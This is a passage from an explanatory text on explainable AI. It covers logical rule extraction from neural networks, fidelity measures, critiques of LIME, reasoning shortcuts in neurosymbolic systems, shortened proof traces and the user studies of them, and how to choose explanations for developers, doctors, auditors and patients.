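grandfather(*X*, *Y*) if male(*X*) and parent(*X*, *Z*) and parent(*Z*, *Y*)

*X*, *Y* and *Z* can stand for anyone, so the rule also applies to families that were not among the examples. Inductive logic programming learns such rules. It starts from background knowledge *B* (here, who is male and who is whose parent), positive examples *E⁺* and negative examples *E⁻*. It then looks for a set of rules *R* such that

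*B* ∧ *R* ⊨ *E⁺*

while *B* ∧ *R* contradicts nothing in *E⁻*. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left. The rules and the background knowledge together must therefore imply every positive example and no negative one.

Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, uses a program called Aleph, which works like this:

1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet. If there is none, stop.
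2. Start with a rule that has no conditions and so covers everything, then try adding conditions. Score each version by the positive examples it covers minus the negative ones.
3. Keep the best rule that covers no negative example, cross off the positive examples it covers and return to step 1.

To explain a network, Rabold sorts the examples by the network's output, so a positive example is a picture the network assigned to the class.

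The first test used artificial drawings of graves and a known definition in place of a network. A grave counted as "iron age" if it had at least two of three properties: a narrow outline, thick corner stones and a northward orientation. From ten positive and ten negative drawings, Aleph in one case produced the rule that every north-facing grave is from the iron age. This rule fits all twenty drawings but is too general. If each property occurs half the time, it agrees with the definition on only three quarters of graves, and a larger sample would probably have revealed the error.

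A second definition required three neighbouring stones of increasing size. Aleph recovered one of the defining rules exactly and left out irrelevant properties such as orientation, though it also produced a rule that was slightly wrong. A heat map could have highlighted the stones without showing that their sizes had to increase.

### Finding concepts in pixels

The drawings came with a list of their properties, but for a photograph someone has to supply the terms that the rules use, since rules about individual pixels would be unreadable. Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, tried training decision trees to imitate networks that classify digits, clothes and small colour photographs. Each question in these trees depends on a weighted sum of all the pixels, which is hard to put into words. To overcome the limitations of this and another method, Wagner turned to named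 concepts combined with logic.

Rabold took the names from people, who had marked which pixels in a set of face photographs belonged to the eyes, nose and mouth. For each part, Rabold trained a small detector on the activations in one layer of the network. The detector could then locate that part in new pictures. A program worked out which parts were above or to the left of others and passed these relations to Aleph, along with the network's outputs.

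A simpler version uses LIME to choose the vocabulary. LIME finds the most important patches in a picture, and the method describes them by colour and position, then swaps them to see whether the network's output changes. Rabold tested it on pictures of coloured blocks, where a "tower" was a blue block with a green and a cyan block on top in either order. With the three most important patches, the method extracted the rule that a cyan block lies on something. With four, the rule was that a cyan block is somewhere above a blue one. Both rules are true of towers but far too general.

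A specialist may need concepts that no existing collection of labelled pictures contains. In another of Rabold's experiments, a user labelled the eyes, ears and whiskers in four cat pictures, and a program extended the labels to a larger set of similar pictures. This improved the match between the concepts and the unlabelled pictures only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes and from 0.33 to 0.34 for ears, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

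A concept bottleneck model is built with a vocabulary of named concepts, such as "opacity" or "enlarged heart". Each concept has a unit in the model's middle layer, and the final decision depends only on these units. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that somebody has to choose suitable concepts and usually label them in the training data. Newer versions avoid the labelling by taking concepts from pretrained language and vision models, but they may inherit those models' errors about the concepts.

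An ontology is a formal description of a subject that lists its concepts and states how they are related, for example that every professor is a researcher and every researcher is a person with a PhD. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes two ways of linking an ontology to a model. The first trains a separate small network for each concept to estimate from the model's activations whether the concept is present. This can be inefficient, because a model has many activations and not every concept can be found in every layer. The second matches the model's input features to concepts in the ontology. A descendant of Trepan uses such a match to favor general concepts when choosing the tests in its decision tree, and in a loan example this changes which features the tree tests.

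Confalonieri and Guizzardi say that both ways need someone to supervise the matching and adjust it by hand, and that there is no set procedure for doing so. If someone has matched "owns a car" to the concept "has savings", every rule that uses the concept will be wrong about savings, but the mistake will not show up as an error in logic.

### Agreement with the model and with the truth

To measure fidelity, Rabold compares the model's output *f*(*e*) with the rules' output *g*(*e*) for every example *e* in a test set *E*:

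fidelity = (number of examples for which *f*(*e*) = *g*(*e*)) / (number of examples in *E*)

This does not depend on the correct answers. The figures below are invented for the earlier example of a network that diagnoses pneumonia mostly from a scanner's mark. The network has classified 1,000 X-rays, and the two candidate explanations are the rule about the mark and a set of rules from a medical textbook.

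| Number of X-rays | Truth | Network | Rule about the mark | Medical rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 100 | pneumonia | healthy | healthy | pneumonia |
| 140 | healthy | pneumonia | pneumonia | healthy |
| 560 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 30 | healthy | healthy | pneumonia | healthy |
| 20 | healthy | healthy | healthy | pneumonia |

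The rule about the mark differs from the network only in the fifth row, so its fidelity is 970 out of 1,000. It differs from the truth in the second, third and fifth rows, which leaves 730 correct answers. The same counts for the other candidates give:

| | Fidelity to the network | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about the mark | 97% | 73% |
| Medical rules | 74% | 98% |
| "Healthy" for every X-ray | 71% | 75% |
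| The network itself | 100% | 76% |

The rule in the third row, which ignores the X-ray altogether, has a fidelity of 71 per cent because the network labels most X-rays as healthy. The medical rules' 74 per cent is therefore almost no evidence that they describe the network. Counting the classes separately also helps. Of the 290 X-rays that the network labels as pneumonia, the rule about the mark matches all 290 and the medical rules match only 150.

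High fidelity does not prove that the network uses the facts named in the rule. If every marked image came from a portable scanner, "portable scanner, therefore pneumonia" would have the same fidelity. One can test whether the network uses the mark by erasing it from some images and running the network again.

Fidelity is even weaker evidence of a network's reasons when the network is almost always right. Rabold tested three networks on pictures of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth were either in their normal places or mixed up. The extracted rules agreed with the networks on 99.05 to 99.75 per cent of the pictures. For two of the networks, the rule was that a normal face has a nose above a mouth and something above the nose. In these pictures, the rule picks out exactly the normal faces, so it agrees with any network whenever that network is right. A network that was right 99 per cent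 of the time for some strange reason would have about the same fidelity score. Fidelity is stronger evidence when the model makes mistakes and the rules reproduce them.

### The criticism of LIME, and the cost of certainty

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb base their complaint that LIME's explanations can have very low fidelity on *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and Garcez, 2019). The two papers share an author, so they are not independent. White and Garcez examined an example from an online tutorial by LIME's inventor, in which LIME explains a random forest's classifications of iris flowers. They recorded the predictions of LIME's linear models, which the software did not display. In about 20 per cent of the explanations, the linear model's prediction differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME's equal-weights fit in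 the loan example had the same kind of error.

White and Garcez propose a method called CLEAR, which tests whether an explanation can predict where the decision changes. Suppose a bank refuses a man who earns $32,000 and would accept him at $35,000. CLEAR finds this change of $3,000 by running the model on a series of salaries. It then fits an equation to the model's outputs for similar applicants, uses the equation to estimate the change, and reports

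fidelity error = |estimated change − actual change|

If the equation gives $2,000, the error is $1,000. CLEAR's equation, unlike LIME's, can include squares and products of features, such as a term for the combined effect of salary and years in work. In five case studies, CLEAR's fidelity was on average more than 40 per cent higher than LIME's. But the measure favours CLEAR, which selects data covering the region up to where the decision changes and can include the points where it changes in the fit. LIME is designed only to imitate the model close to the original input.

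The iris result is harder to dismiss, because any linear model used to describe a prediction should closely match that prediction. White and Garcez say that Ribeiro and colleagues, who had recommended showing users how well the linear model fits, later acknowledged that LIME does not measure its own fidelity.

Their later method, Anchors, produces rules and reports the precision and coverage of each. One rule might be that if a person has never married and is under 28, the model predicts an income below $50,000, with a precision of 97 per cent and a coverage of 15 per cent. Precision is the rule's fidelity within the cases it covers, and coverage is the share of all cases it covers. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) describes a later version of CLEAR for images, which uses artificially generated pictures. Popular local methods have been criticised for not reporting their fidelity,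 and people can address this by using methods that do.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb would prefer a guarantee to a measurement. A sound extraction method provably converges to high fidelity, but they note that soundness normally comes with exponential cost, so a measurement may be all that is available in practice. Since then, the programs for sufficient reasons have brought proofs about single decisions to larger networks, with cautious bounds and small permitted changes. A general rule is harder to prove because it has to hold for every input that fits it, however different from the examples.

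Marra and colleagues object to the blanket claim that logical methods cannot scale. Some newer algorithms for calculating probabilities from logical formulas give guaranteed lower and upper bounds, and keep narrowing the gap between them for as long as the user lets them run. This reduces the computation needed to reason with rules that one already has, but it does not solve the separate problem of extracting provably correct rules from a large network.

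### Reasoning with the rules

Once the auditor has rules for the loan model, she can combine them with other knowledge. Suppose the bank's policy forbids refusing anyone solely because of an earlier default. She can see, before any applicant complains, that the extracted rule "refuse if there was an earlier default" breaks this policy. If she also knows that debt collectors call only people who have defaulted, she can infer that the model refuses everyone a collector has called. She could not have drawn either conclusion from the Shapley values, which were the same for a bank that follows a different rule.

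Rule extraction can also reveal discrimination that a bank has tried to prevent. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that many companies have removed protected variables such as gender and race from their models as a precaution. Other variables can act as proxies for the missing ones, so the removal may hide a bias that rule extraction could have shown.

Rules can be used to answer what-if questions about whole groups. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and Garcez (2025) value an explicit description because it lets people ask what a change would do without making it. Running the model again is easier and safer for a single applicant, but a rule can show at once that raising incomes would make no difference to anyone with an earlier default.

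Answers obtained by reasoning with extracted rules describe the model and may not be true of the world. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue that rules of the form "if *A* then *B*" allow a network to go beyond association, the lowest level in Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, to interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl's example of a question about an intervention is what will happen if a shop doubles its price. Rules extracted from a network trained on past sales can show what the network would predict at the new price, but they show how customers would react only if the network has already learned that correctly.

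A what-if question can also expose a gap in the rules. For AlexNet, one of the three networks in Rabold's face experiment, the published rule requires some part of the face to be above both the nose and the mouth, and to the left of the nose. It does not require the nose to be above the mouth, so a face with the two swapped would also satisfy it. Running AlexNet on such a face would show whether the network has the same gap or only the rule does.

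Extracted rules can also extend a regularity beyond the training data. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of a network that has learned to return whatever number it receives, *f*(*x*) = *x*. The formula works for any number, while the network may fail on numbers far from those it was trained on. If the network returns 4,100 for an input of 5,000, the formula gives the correct answer for the task but doesn't describe what the network does. Anyone extracting a rule therefore has to decide whether it is meant to describe the network or replace it.

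In some systems, the rules are part of the model, so any extrapolation from them is the model's own. Marra and colleagues cite one that was trained to add short numbers and did better than purely neural models on longer ones. It also outperformed them on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks than in training. Marra and colleagues add that such gains depend on whether the rules still hold in the new setting.

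Deleting a bad rule from the extracted set doesn't change the network, so correcting the model takes an extra step. Tran and colleagues describe a cycle of extracting rules during training, reasoning about them, revising those that the data contradict, and putting the results back into the network. They tested the last step on pictures of objects. People supplied the rule that one object is part of another exactly when its type is normally part of the other's type, as screens are parts of televisions. When the networks recognised a screen and a television, a logical layer inferred that the screen was part of the television, and this conclusion helped train the network for part-whole relations.

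The system scored 0.645 out of 1 for these relations, compared with 0.598, 0.605 and 0.644 for three rival systems. None of the rivals had the rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the system's design. It also doesn't test the complete cycle, because the rule didn't come from a trained network.

Wagner applied the same idea to fairness by adding logical constraints to a network's training. The trained network was more accurate than another constraint-based method and still fair by two common measures. Wagner used SHAP scores, a statistical explanation, from before and after training to check how the logical constraints changed the disparity between groups. Marra and colleagues warn that penalties during training make a network more likely to follow a rule but do not guarantee that it will. A guarantee requires a separate layer that checks each output while the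 system is in use and rejects or repairs any that break the rule.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network turns raw inputs into symbols such as "red light", and a logical part reasons with those symbols. Marra and colleagues say that explanations of such a system are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. If the network has given a symbol the wrong meaning, the explanation can be misleading even when every step of the reasoning is valid.

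One of their examples is a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In training, the system learns only whether stopping was right. Both symbols lead to the same decision, so the network can represent pedestrians as red lights without ever making a mistake. This is a reasoning shortcut. It becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians:

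| Scene | Symbol from the network | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | red light | stops, correctly | drives on, correctly |
| Green light, pedestrian on the road | red light | stops, correctly | drives on, wrongly |

Their second example concerns a network that reads handwritten digits. It gets three images at a time and is trained only to make its numbers for the first two add up to its number for the third. It can do this by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. For images of 3, 5 and 8, the proof would be that the first digit is 0 and the second is 0, so the third is 0. The arithmetic is correct, but all three readings are wrong. In the original version of the task, the training data include the actual sum, so a network that read 3 and 5 as zeros would fail.

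Measuring fidelity does not expose this fault. The driving system does apply its rule, so the rule's fidelity is 100 per cent, and in an ordinary car the system's decisions are all correct. Someone has to check the symbols themselves, by labelling what is in a sample of scenes and comparing the labels with the network's output. A few scenes with a pedestrian and a green light would be enough to reveal the fault. A heat map for the symbol "red light" might also reveal it, by highlighting the pedestrian. Marra and colleagues suggest tracing the computation inside the network to investigate how it produces its symbols.

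Labelling the concepts in the training data, as concept bottleneck models do, makes shortcuts less likely. So does letting users correct individual symbols, if they understand the concepts. Adding more logical rules can rule out some wrong meanings. If the training data for the driving system had included emergency vehicles and their separate rule, treating pedestrians as red lights would have caused errors. But several sets of meanings may still satisfy all the rules, and Marra and colleagues caution that satisfying them need not single out the intended set.

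Rules extracted from an ordinary network can have the same weakness if their concepts come from trained detectors. Suppose a detector for "opacity in the lung" has learned to respond to a hospital tag. The rule "opacity and fever, therefore pneumonia" could then have high fidelity to the network and look medically sound. A doctor reading the rule would have no reason to doubt it unless she saw the X-rays that triggered the detector.

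## Making a logical explanation short enough to understand

A proof trace can list every rule and fact correctly and still be useless to its reader. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) notes that traces from early expert systems were often complex and hard for developers to interpret, and that end users found them largely unintelligible.

Part of the trouble was the size of the traces. If every conclusion rests on three others, a trace that goes down five levels ends in 243 facts. MYCIN's HOW command kept the screen tidy but didn't show users which branches were worth opening. Shortening a trace also does not solve the other problem, which was that specialists did not recognise the system's way of reasoning. Researchers responded by rebuilding knowledge bases so that the steps looked more familiar, but by then the boom in expert systems was effectively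 over and few people adopted the idea.

### Removing and merging details

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, study two ways to simplify a trace, a process they call abstraction. Removal drops a detail altogether, and clustering merges several details into one. Their example is a small program that decides whether a flower has a scent:

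```
needs water   if   habitat is water
needs water   if   habitat is mud
has scent     if   leaves are spiky, and needs water,
                   and head is larger than leaves
```

They apply it to three flowers:

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spiky | water | larger than leaves | yes |
| B | spiky | mud | smaller than leaves | no |
| C | spiky | sand | larger than leaves | no |

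All three flowers have spiky leaves, so this fact cannot help anyone tell the scented flower from the others, and they remove it. Water and mud both lead to the conclusion "needs water", so they merge the two into "water or mud". The trace for flower A changes as follows:

```
FULL                                SHORTENED
has scent                           has scent
    leaves are spiky                    needs water
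    needs water                             habitat is water or mud
        habitat is water                head is larger than leaves
    head is larger than leaves
```

To check that a simplification is safe, one can get a simplified answer for each flower in two ways. One way is to run the full program and then simplify its conclusions. The other is to simplify the program and the description of the flower, and then run the simplified program. If both give the same answer for every flower in the chosen set, the simplification is safe for that set. In symbols,

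*m*(*AS*(*P* ∪ *F*)) = *AS*(*m*(*P*) ∪ *m*(*F*)) for every case *F* in the set

where *P* is the program, *F* contains the facts about one case, *m* is the simplification and *AS* stands for the program's solutions. (The letters come from answer set programming, the logic language they use.)

The condition doesn't require the two programs to agree about other flowers. If a fourth flower has smooth leaves, a large head and a watery habitat, the full program concludes that it has no scent, while the shortened program concludes that it does. Earlier definitions, some by the same researchers, required the answers to match whatever facts anyone added, so they would not have allowed "spiky" to be removed. Saribatur and colleagues relaxed this requirement because it was too restrictive for practical use. A sufficient reason for flower A's scent would also include the spiky leaves, because it has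 to hold for every possible flower.

Merging water and mud is safer. In this program the habitat matters only because it determines whether a flower needs water, so the merged version gives the right answer for any flower. It would fail if someone added a rule about mud alone, for instance that flowers growing in mud have shallow roots.

A shortened explanation can mislead someone who wants to act on it, even if it passes the test. Suppose the bank from the loan example uses last year's applicants at one branch as its set of cases, and all of them had low incomes. The bank can then remove low income from the rule, leaving "refuse if there was an earlier default or debt is high". This gives the right decision for everyone in the set. But an applicant with high debt, a low income and no earlier default would hear only that her debt was too high, and not that a better-paid job would also have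 got her the loan. Shortening a rule this way drops facts that never vary in the records, and the applicant may be able to change some of them.

### An experiment with flowers, mushrooms and cacti

Saribatur and colleagues tested whether shorter traces help people by teaching participants recruited online to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each kind, participants studied two examples that belonged to the class, with an explanation of why. They then classified six new cases, three of which belonged to the class, with no explanation in view. The full explanation for one slow-growing cactus listed its many arms, short height, few spines, flowers, thick stem and flattened shape, grouped the way the program's rules had used them.

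The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which saw different versions of the explanations. Each *p*-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good.

| Version of the explanations | People | Accuracy, compared with the full trace | Answer time, compared with the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 19 | | |
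| Clustering only | 19 | higher (*p* = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal only | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Clustering and removal | 44 | higher (*p* = 0.016) | shorter (*p* = 0.018) |

The group sizes add up to 97, but the paper reports a sample of 99, and the exclusions it lists would leave 98. This mismatch probably matters less than the uneven group sizes, since only 15 people saw explanations shortened by removal alone.

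Across all four groups, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was just below the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.049). The p-value of 0.009 for clustering is what an ordinary *t*-test gives for two groups of 19. But four groups make six possible pairs, and the simplest correction for testing several pairs multiplies the p-value by six, which raises it to 0.054, just above the threshold. The result is promising, but a larger study could overturn it.

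If clustering does help, it may be because it adds information about the rule rather than because it shortens the explanation. The full trace for a flower that grows in water mentions only water, so someone who then has to classify a flower growing in mud can't tell whether mud also satisfies the rule. The clustered explanation, "water or mud", includes that information. It is less specific about the first flower but covers more flowers. A fairer test of brevity would give both groups the alternatives and vary only the length.

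The paper reports that clustering improves understanding and that removal reduces cognitive effort, measured by answer time. The claim about removal is too general. People who saw explanations with both operations answered faster than those who saw the full trace or clustering alone (*p* = 0.017 for the latter). The combined version differs from the clustered one only in removal, so removal does seem to save time once an explanation has been clustered. The study found no significant saving from removal alone, though with 15 people it could easily have missed one. The researchers also used all the cases in a domain, including the test cases, as their chosen set, so participants never met a case where a removed fact mattered, as a bank clerk eventually would.

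Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy either. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that the full explanations may already have been simple enough. They also suggest that removal may keep only what distinguishes one case from another. To decide whether a cat is Siamese, for example, one looks at its eye colour and ignores its whiskers, which all cats have. Readers who don't know why the explanation omits the whiskers may find it harder to apply to a new cat.

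The version of the explanation did not significantly affect participants' confidence (*p* = 0.19) or how useful they found the explanations. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong, so they had some sense of how well they were doing.

In *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, an earlier study with a similar design, Saribatur, Langer and colleagues tested 71 students and found that abstraction had no significant effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.53) or confidence (*p* = 0.91). They had asked whether each specimen was "dangerous", and they suspect that some students said yes to be on the safe side. The later study sensibly used neutral properties such as scent, but its positive result is still one of two attempts.

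### What people want to keep

The flower program contains few kinds of information to remove. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, worked with longer traces from a reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing. They shortened the traces with three rules:

- *Flatten logic* removes restatements and trivial steps, such as combining two known facts into one statement.
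- *Flatten rules* removes the general rules that connect the facts to a conclusion.
- *Filter knowledge* removes background facts, such as the location of a port.

In one study, 111 people saw pairs of explanations for events at sea or in the weather, one shorter than the other. They rated each explanation on whether it helped them understand the prediction and whether it was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. In ten of the 18 comparisons, they rated the longer explanation significantly higher on all five questions, using a fairly lenient significance threshold (0.1).

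Participants could do without trivial logical steps. They rated explanations about equally with and without them, and 65 per cent said that the longer version contained no additional helpful information. They could also do without common-sense facts, such as the statement in a heatwave explanation that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25 degrees. But other background facts were useful. One participant needed the humidity level to see why lightning and pollen could cause an asthma attack.

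Many participants also valued the general rules, which explained how the separate facts were related. Five people with a defence background rated explanations of the maritime events, and one pointed out that "illegal fishing activities", as the system defined them, need not involve any fish. The conclusion made little sense without that definition. An explainer who wants to save space should therefore cut repetition and obvious steps first, and keep any definition that differs from ordinary usage.

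Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not how well the explanations helped anyone make a decision. People's opinions of an explanation don't always match how much it helps them. In the experiment with plants and mushrooms, the groups differed in accuracy but rated their explanations as equally useful.

### Short rules and familiar names

A reader may not connect a list such as "water or mud" with a general idea such as "wet". Naming the merged details can also shorten a set of rules much further. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) showed how much this helps in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, where they gave 78 cognitive science students rules for family relations in Prolog, a logic programming language that all of them had studied. Defining a great-grandparent using only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules, one for every sequence of fathers and mothers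 over three generations. With the concept "parent", it takes one rule, plus two to define a parent.

The programs labelled the new concept *p1* instead of "parent", as a program that invents its own concepts would, so readers had to work out what it meant. Students answered seven questions about each relation. The extra concept did not improve scores in general. For great-grandparents, scores were about 1.6 points higher with it when "father" and "mother" also had meaningless labels and students had not yet had to name the relation, but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09).

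The number of rules was a poor guide to difficulty. "Ancestor" needs at most four rules, half as many as the long version of "great-grandparent", but its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Students averaged about 4.2 out of 7 for ancestors and 6.2 for great-grandparents. The ancestor questions always came last, so fatigue may explain some of the gap. Only 32 of the 78 students named the relation correctly, and they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Muggleton and colleagues recognise that having a name may have helped students answer, or that answering the questions may have helped them find the name.

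Ontologies supply concepts that already have names. In an example from Confalonieri and Guizzardi, a doctor reads that a patient has an 89 per cent probability of a heart attack because of asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping" peak segment. A lay reader sees a "high" risk because of high blood pressure, which the example's small ontology defines as the combination of those two findings. The lay version is easier to read, but people tend to take a familiar name in its everyday sense. Most patients would assume that someone had measured their blood pressure. The example's scale also counts every risk up to 50 per cent as low, so patients with risks of 5 and 45 per cent would see the same word.

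Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues tested a similar idea on people, using Trepan Reloaded, the descendant of Trepan that prefers general concepts when it builds a decision tree. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), their study found that people understood explanations more easily when the explanations' structure resembled their own understanding of the data. Confalonieri and Guizzardi also report that the ontology made the trees more understandable. But an ontology can also change which features a tree tests, so if people understood the whole tree better, that would not show that the general terms were the reason.

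### When learned rules help, and when they harm

So far, people have mostly seen longer and shorter versions of the same explanation. A more basic question is whether a logical explanation is better than none. In the 1980s, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard, which he called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data alone.

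Muggleton and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 43 students who also knew Prolog. They disguised the grandparent relation as an invented chemistry problem about which substances react exothermically (give off heat). Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned four rules from examples. The researchers asked 22 of the students to find the rules from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24.

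Some of this improvement could have come from practice, because the same people took both tests. But the remaining 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, still far above 1.76, so the rules themselves probably account for most of the improvement. The experiment compares rules only with unexplained examples, so another kind of explanation might have worked as well. It also provides little evidence about readers who have never studied logic.

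Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They define the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples without it

An explanation is beneficial if this number is positive and harmful if it is negative.

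The researchers first tried noughts and crosses with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as a contest for nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource, each of which corresponds to a line of three squares in the original game. A program learned rules for choosing a winning move, using the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

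Ninety online workers took part, and the main analysis covers 58 whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low. Half of these trained by choosing moves and seeing which were right. The other half also saw words and pictures, based on the learned rules, that explained why a move was right or wrong. Everyone then chose moves in 15 positions.

| Position | Learned rule | Effect of the explanations |
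|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | no significant effect |
| Win in two moves | Leave yourself with two pairs and your opponent with none | beneficial (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Leave yourself with exactly one pair, so that once your opponent blocks it you can win in two moves | harmful (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, meaning that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails this test, because any player would look for a line to complete anyway. The rule for winning in two moves passes, because counting pairs saves the player from imagining every possible reply.

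The rules must also be few enough to learn. Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search among all the sets of rules that one could build from the available concepts. With *m* templates for rules, *p* concepts and at most *j* conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is

(*m* × *p*^(*j*+1))^*n*

In the game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. Participants' written accounts of their strategies suggested that the online workers could manage about two rules, or roughly a thousand possibilities. A small group of students could manage about four, or roughly a million. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possibilities. People who try to learn it probably pick up only part of it, which can be worse than learning none of it.

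The idea is plausible, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same experiment they use the limits to explain, so the good fit is not an independent test. The benefit and the harm also both come from one sample of 58 people. Only nine students were in the main analysis, too few to confirm either effect.

The chemistry experiment fits the same account, since the students could not find the rules unaided but could apply four short ones once they had them. This suggests that a logical explanation is most useful when a task is hard to work out from examples but has a solution short enough to hold in mind. The bank's loan rule is short enough, but a new clerk who must predict decisions from a book of 3,000 rules needs some way of learning them.

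For such cases, Ai and colleagues propose dividing a long strategy into parts and teaching the easy ones first. In the island game, people would first learn to recognise positions they can win in two moves, then learn how to reach them. Researchers still need to test the proposal with people, ideally by comparing them with a group that is taught the whole strategy at once.

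## Choosing an explanation for a person and a question, and testing it

The usual advice matches an explanation to the reader's job. A job is a poor guide, because the same doctor may want to know why a network labelled one X-ray as pneumonia and, an hour later, how often that label is wrong. Four questions narrow the choice better:

1. Who is asking? This determines what the person already knows and has access to. A developer can run the model again, while a patient may have only a letter.
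2. What do they want to know?
3. What will they do next? Repairing a network, treating a patient, banning a product and making a complaint all require different information.
4. In what vocabulary do they think? Developers can work with pixels and activations, but doctors think in medical findings and patients in everyday words.

What the person wants to know usually settles the kind of explanation:

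| What the person wants to know | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which parts of this input moved the output, and by how much? | Feature attribution, with its baseline |
| Which facts were enough to fix the output? | Sufficient reason |
| What would have to change? | Contrastive explanation, or another run of the model |
| How did a rule-based system reach this conclusion? | Proof trace |
| How does the model treat everybody? | Extracted rules, with their fidelity |
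| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Error rates by subgroup |

A plain "why" question can still be ambiguous. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a heat map that highlights the texture of a dog's fur. The map may explain why a network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but not why it chose "dog" rather than "cat". So it helps to ask people which other output they had in mind.

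### One pneumonia network, four people

Consider again the network that diagnoses pneumonia mostly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Dividing the same 1,000 invented X-rays by whether they have the mark gives these error rates:

| X-rays | With pneumonia | Missed | Healthy | Wrongly labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 150 | 0 | 170 | 140 (82%) |
| No mark | 100 | 100 (100%) | 580 | 0 |
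| All | 250 | 100 (40%) | 750 | 140 (19%) |

The network misses every case of pneumonia without the mark. Four people could use each kind of explanation as follows:

| | Heat map | Error rates | Sufficient reason | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Form a suspicion about the mark | Notice that errors depend on the scanner | Choose what to alter in a test | Find other X-rays with the same fault |
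| Doctor | Check whether the result depends on the lungs | Decide how much weight to give the result | Reject a result that depends on the mark | Know which X-rays to read without the network |
| Auditor | Illustrate one case | Measure who is harmed and how often | Examine one complaint | Compare the network with the hospital's policy |
| Patient | Ask a doctor about the highlighted area | Learn how often such results are wrong | Name a fact to dispute | Understand why other patients had the same problem |

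The developer needs statistics and logic at different stages of her investigation. She doesn't know about the mark at first. Error rates for each scanner would alert her to a problem, and a heat map might suggest the cause, which she can test. The rule "mark present, therefore pneumonia" then helps her estimate how many past results the fault affected.

The doctor has to decide whether to treat someone. Of the 290 X-rays that the network labelled as pneumonia, 150 really showed it, so the label is right about 52 per cent of the time. Since a quarter of all the patients have pneumonia, a positive result roughly doubles the probability of pneumonia, and a negative one lowers it to 14 per cent. She can't get these figures from a heat map or a proof. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a narrower use for heat maps of radiographs, which is to let the reader check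 whether the output relates to the appropriate area of the image. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests contrastive explanations for doctors, since knowing what would have led to a different result may help them decide whether to agree.

The evidence that heat maps improve diagnosis is weak. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, who were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The heat map added less than one percentage point, and 31 per cent of the changes of mind it prompted were wrong. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from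 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always saw the heat maps on their second reading of the same scans, so familiarity could explain some or all of the improvement.

Doctors' own opinions are more positive, though not conclusive. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at least 3 out of 5, and six rated it lower. Supporters said it helped confirm their suspicions, which may be the same effect that critics described as cognitive bias.

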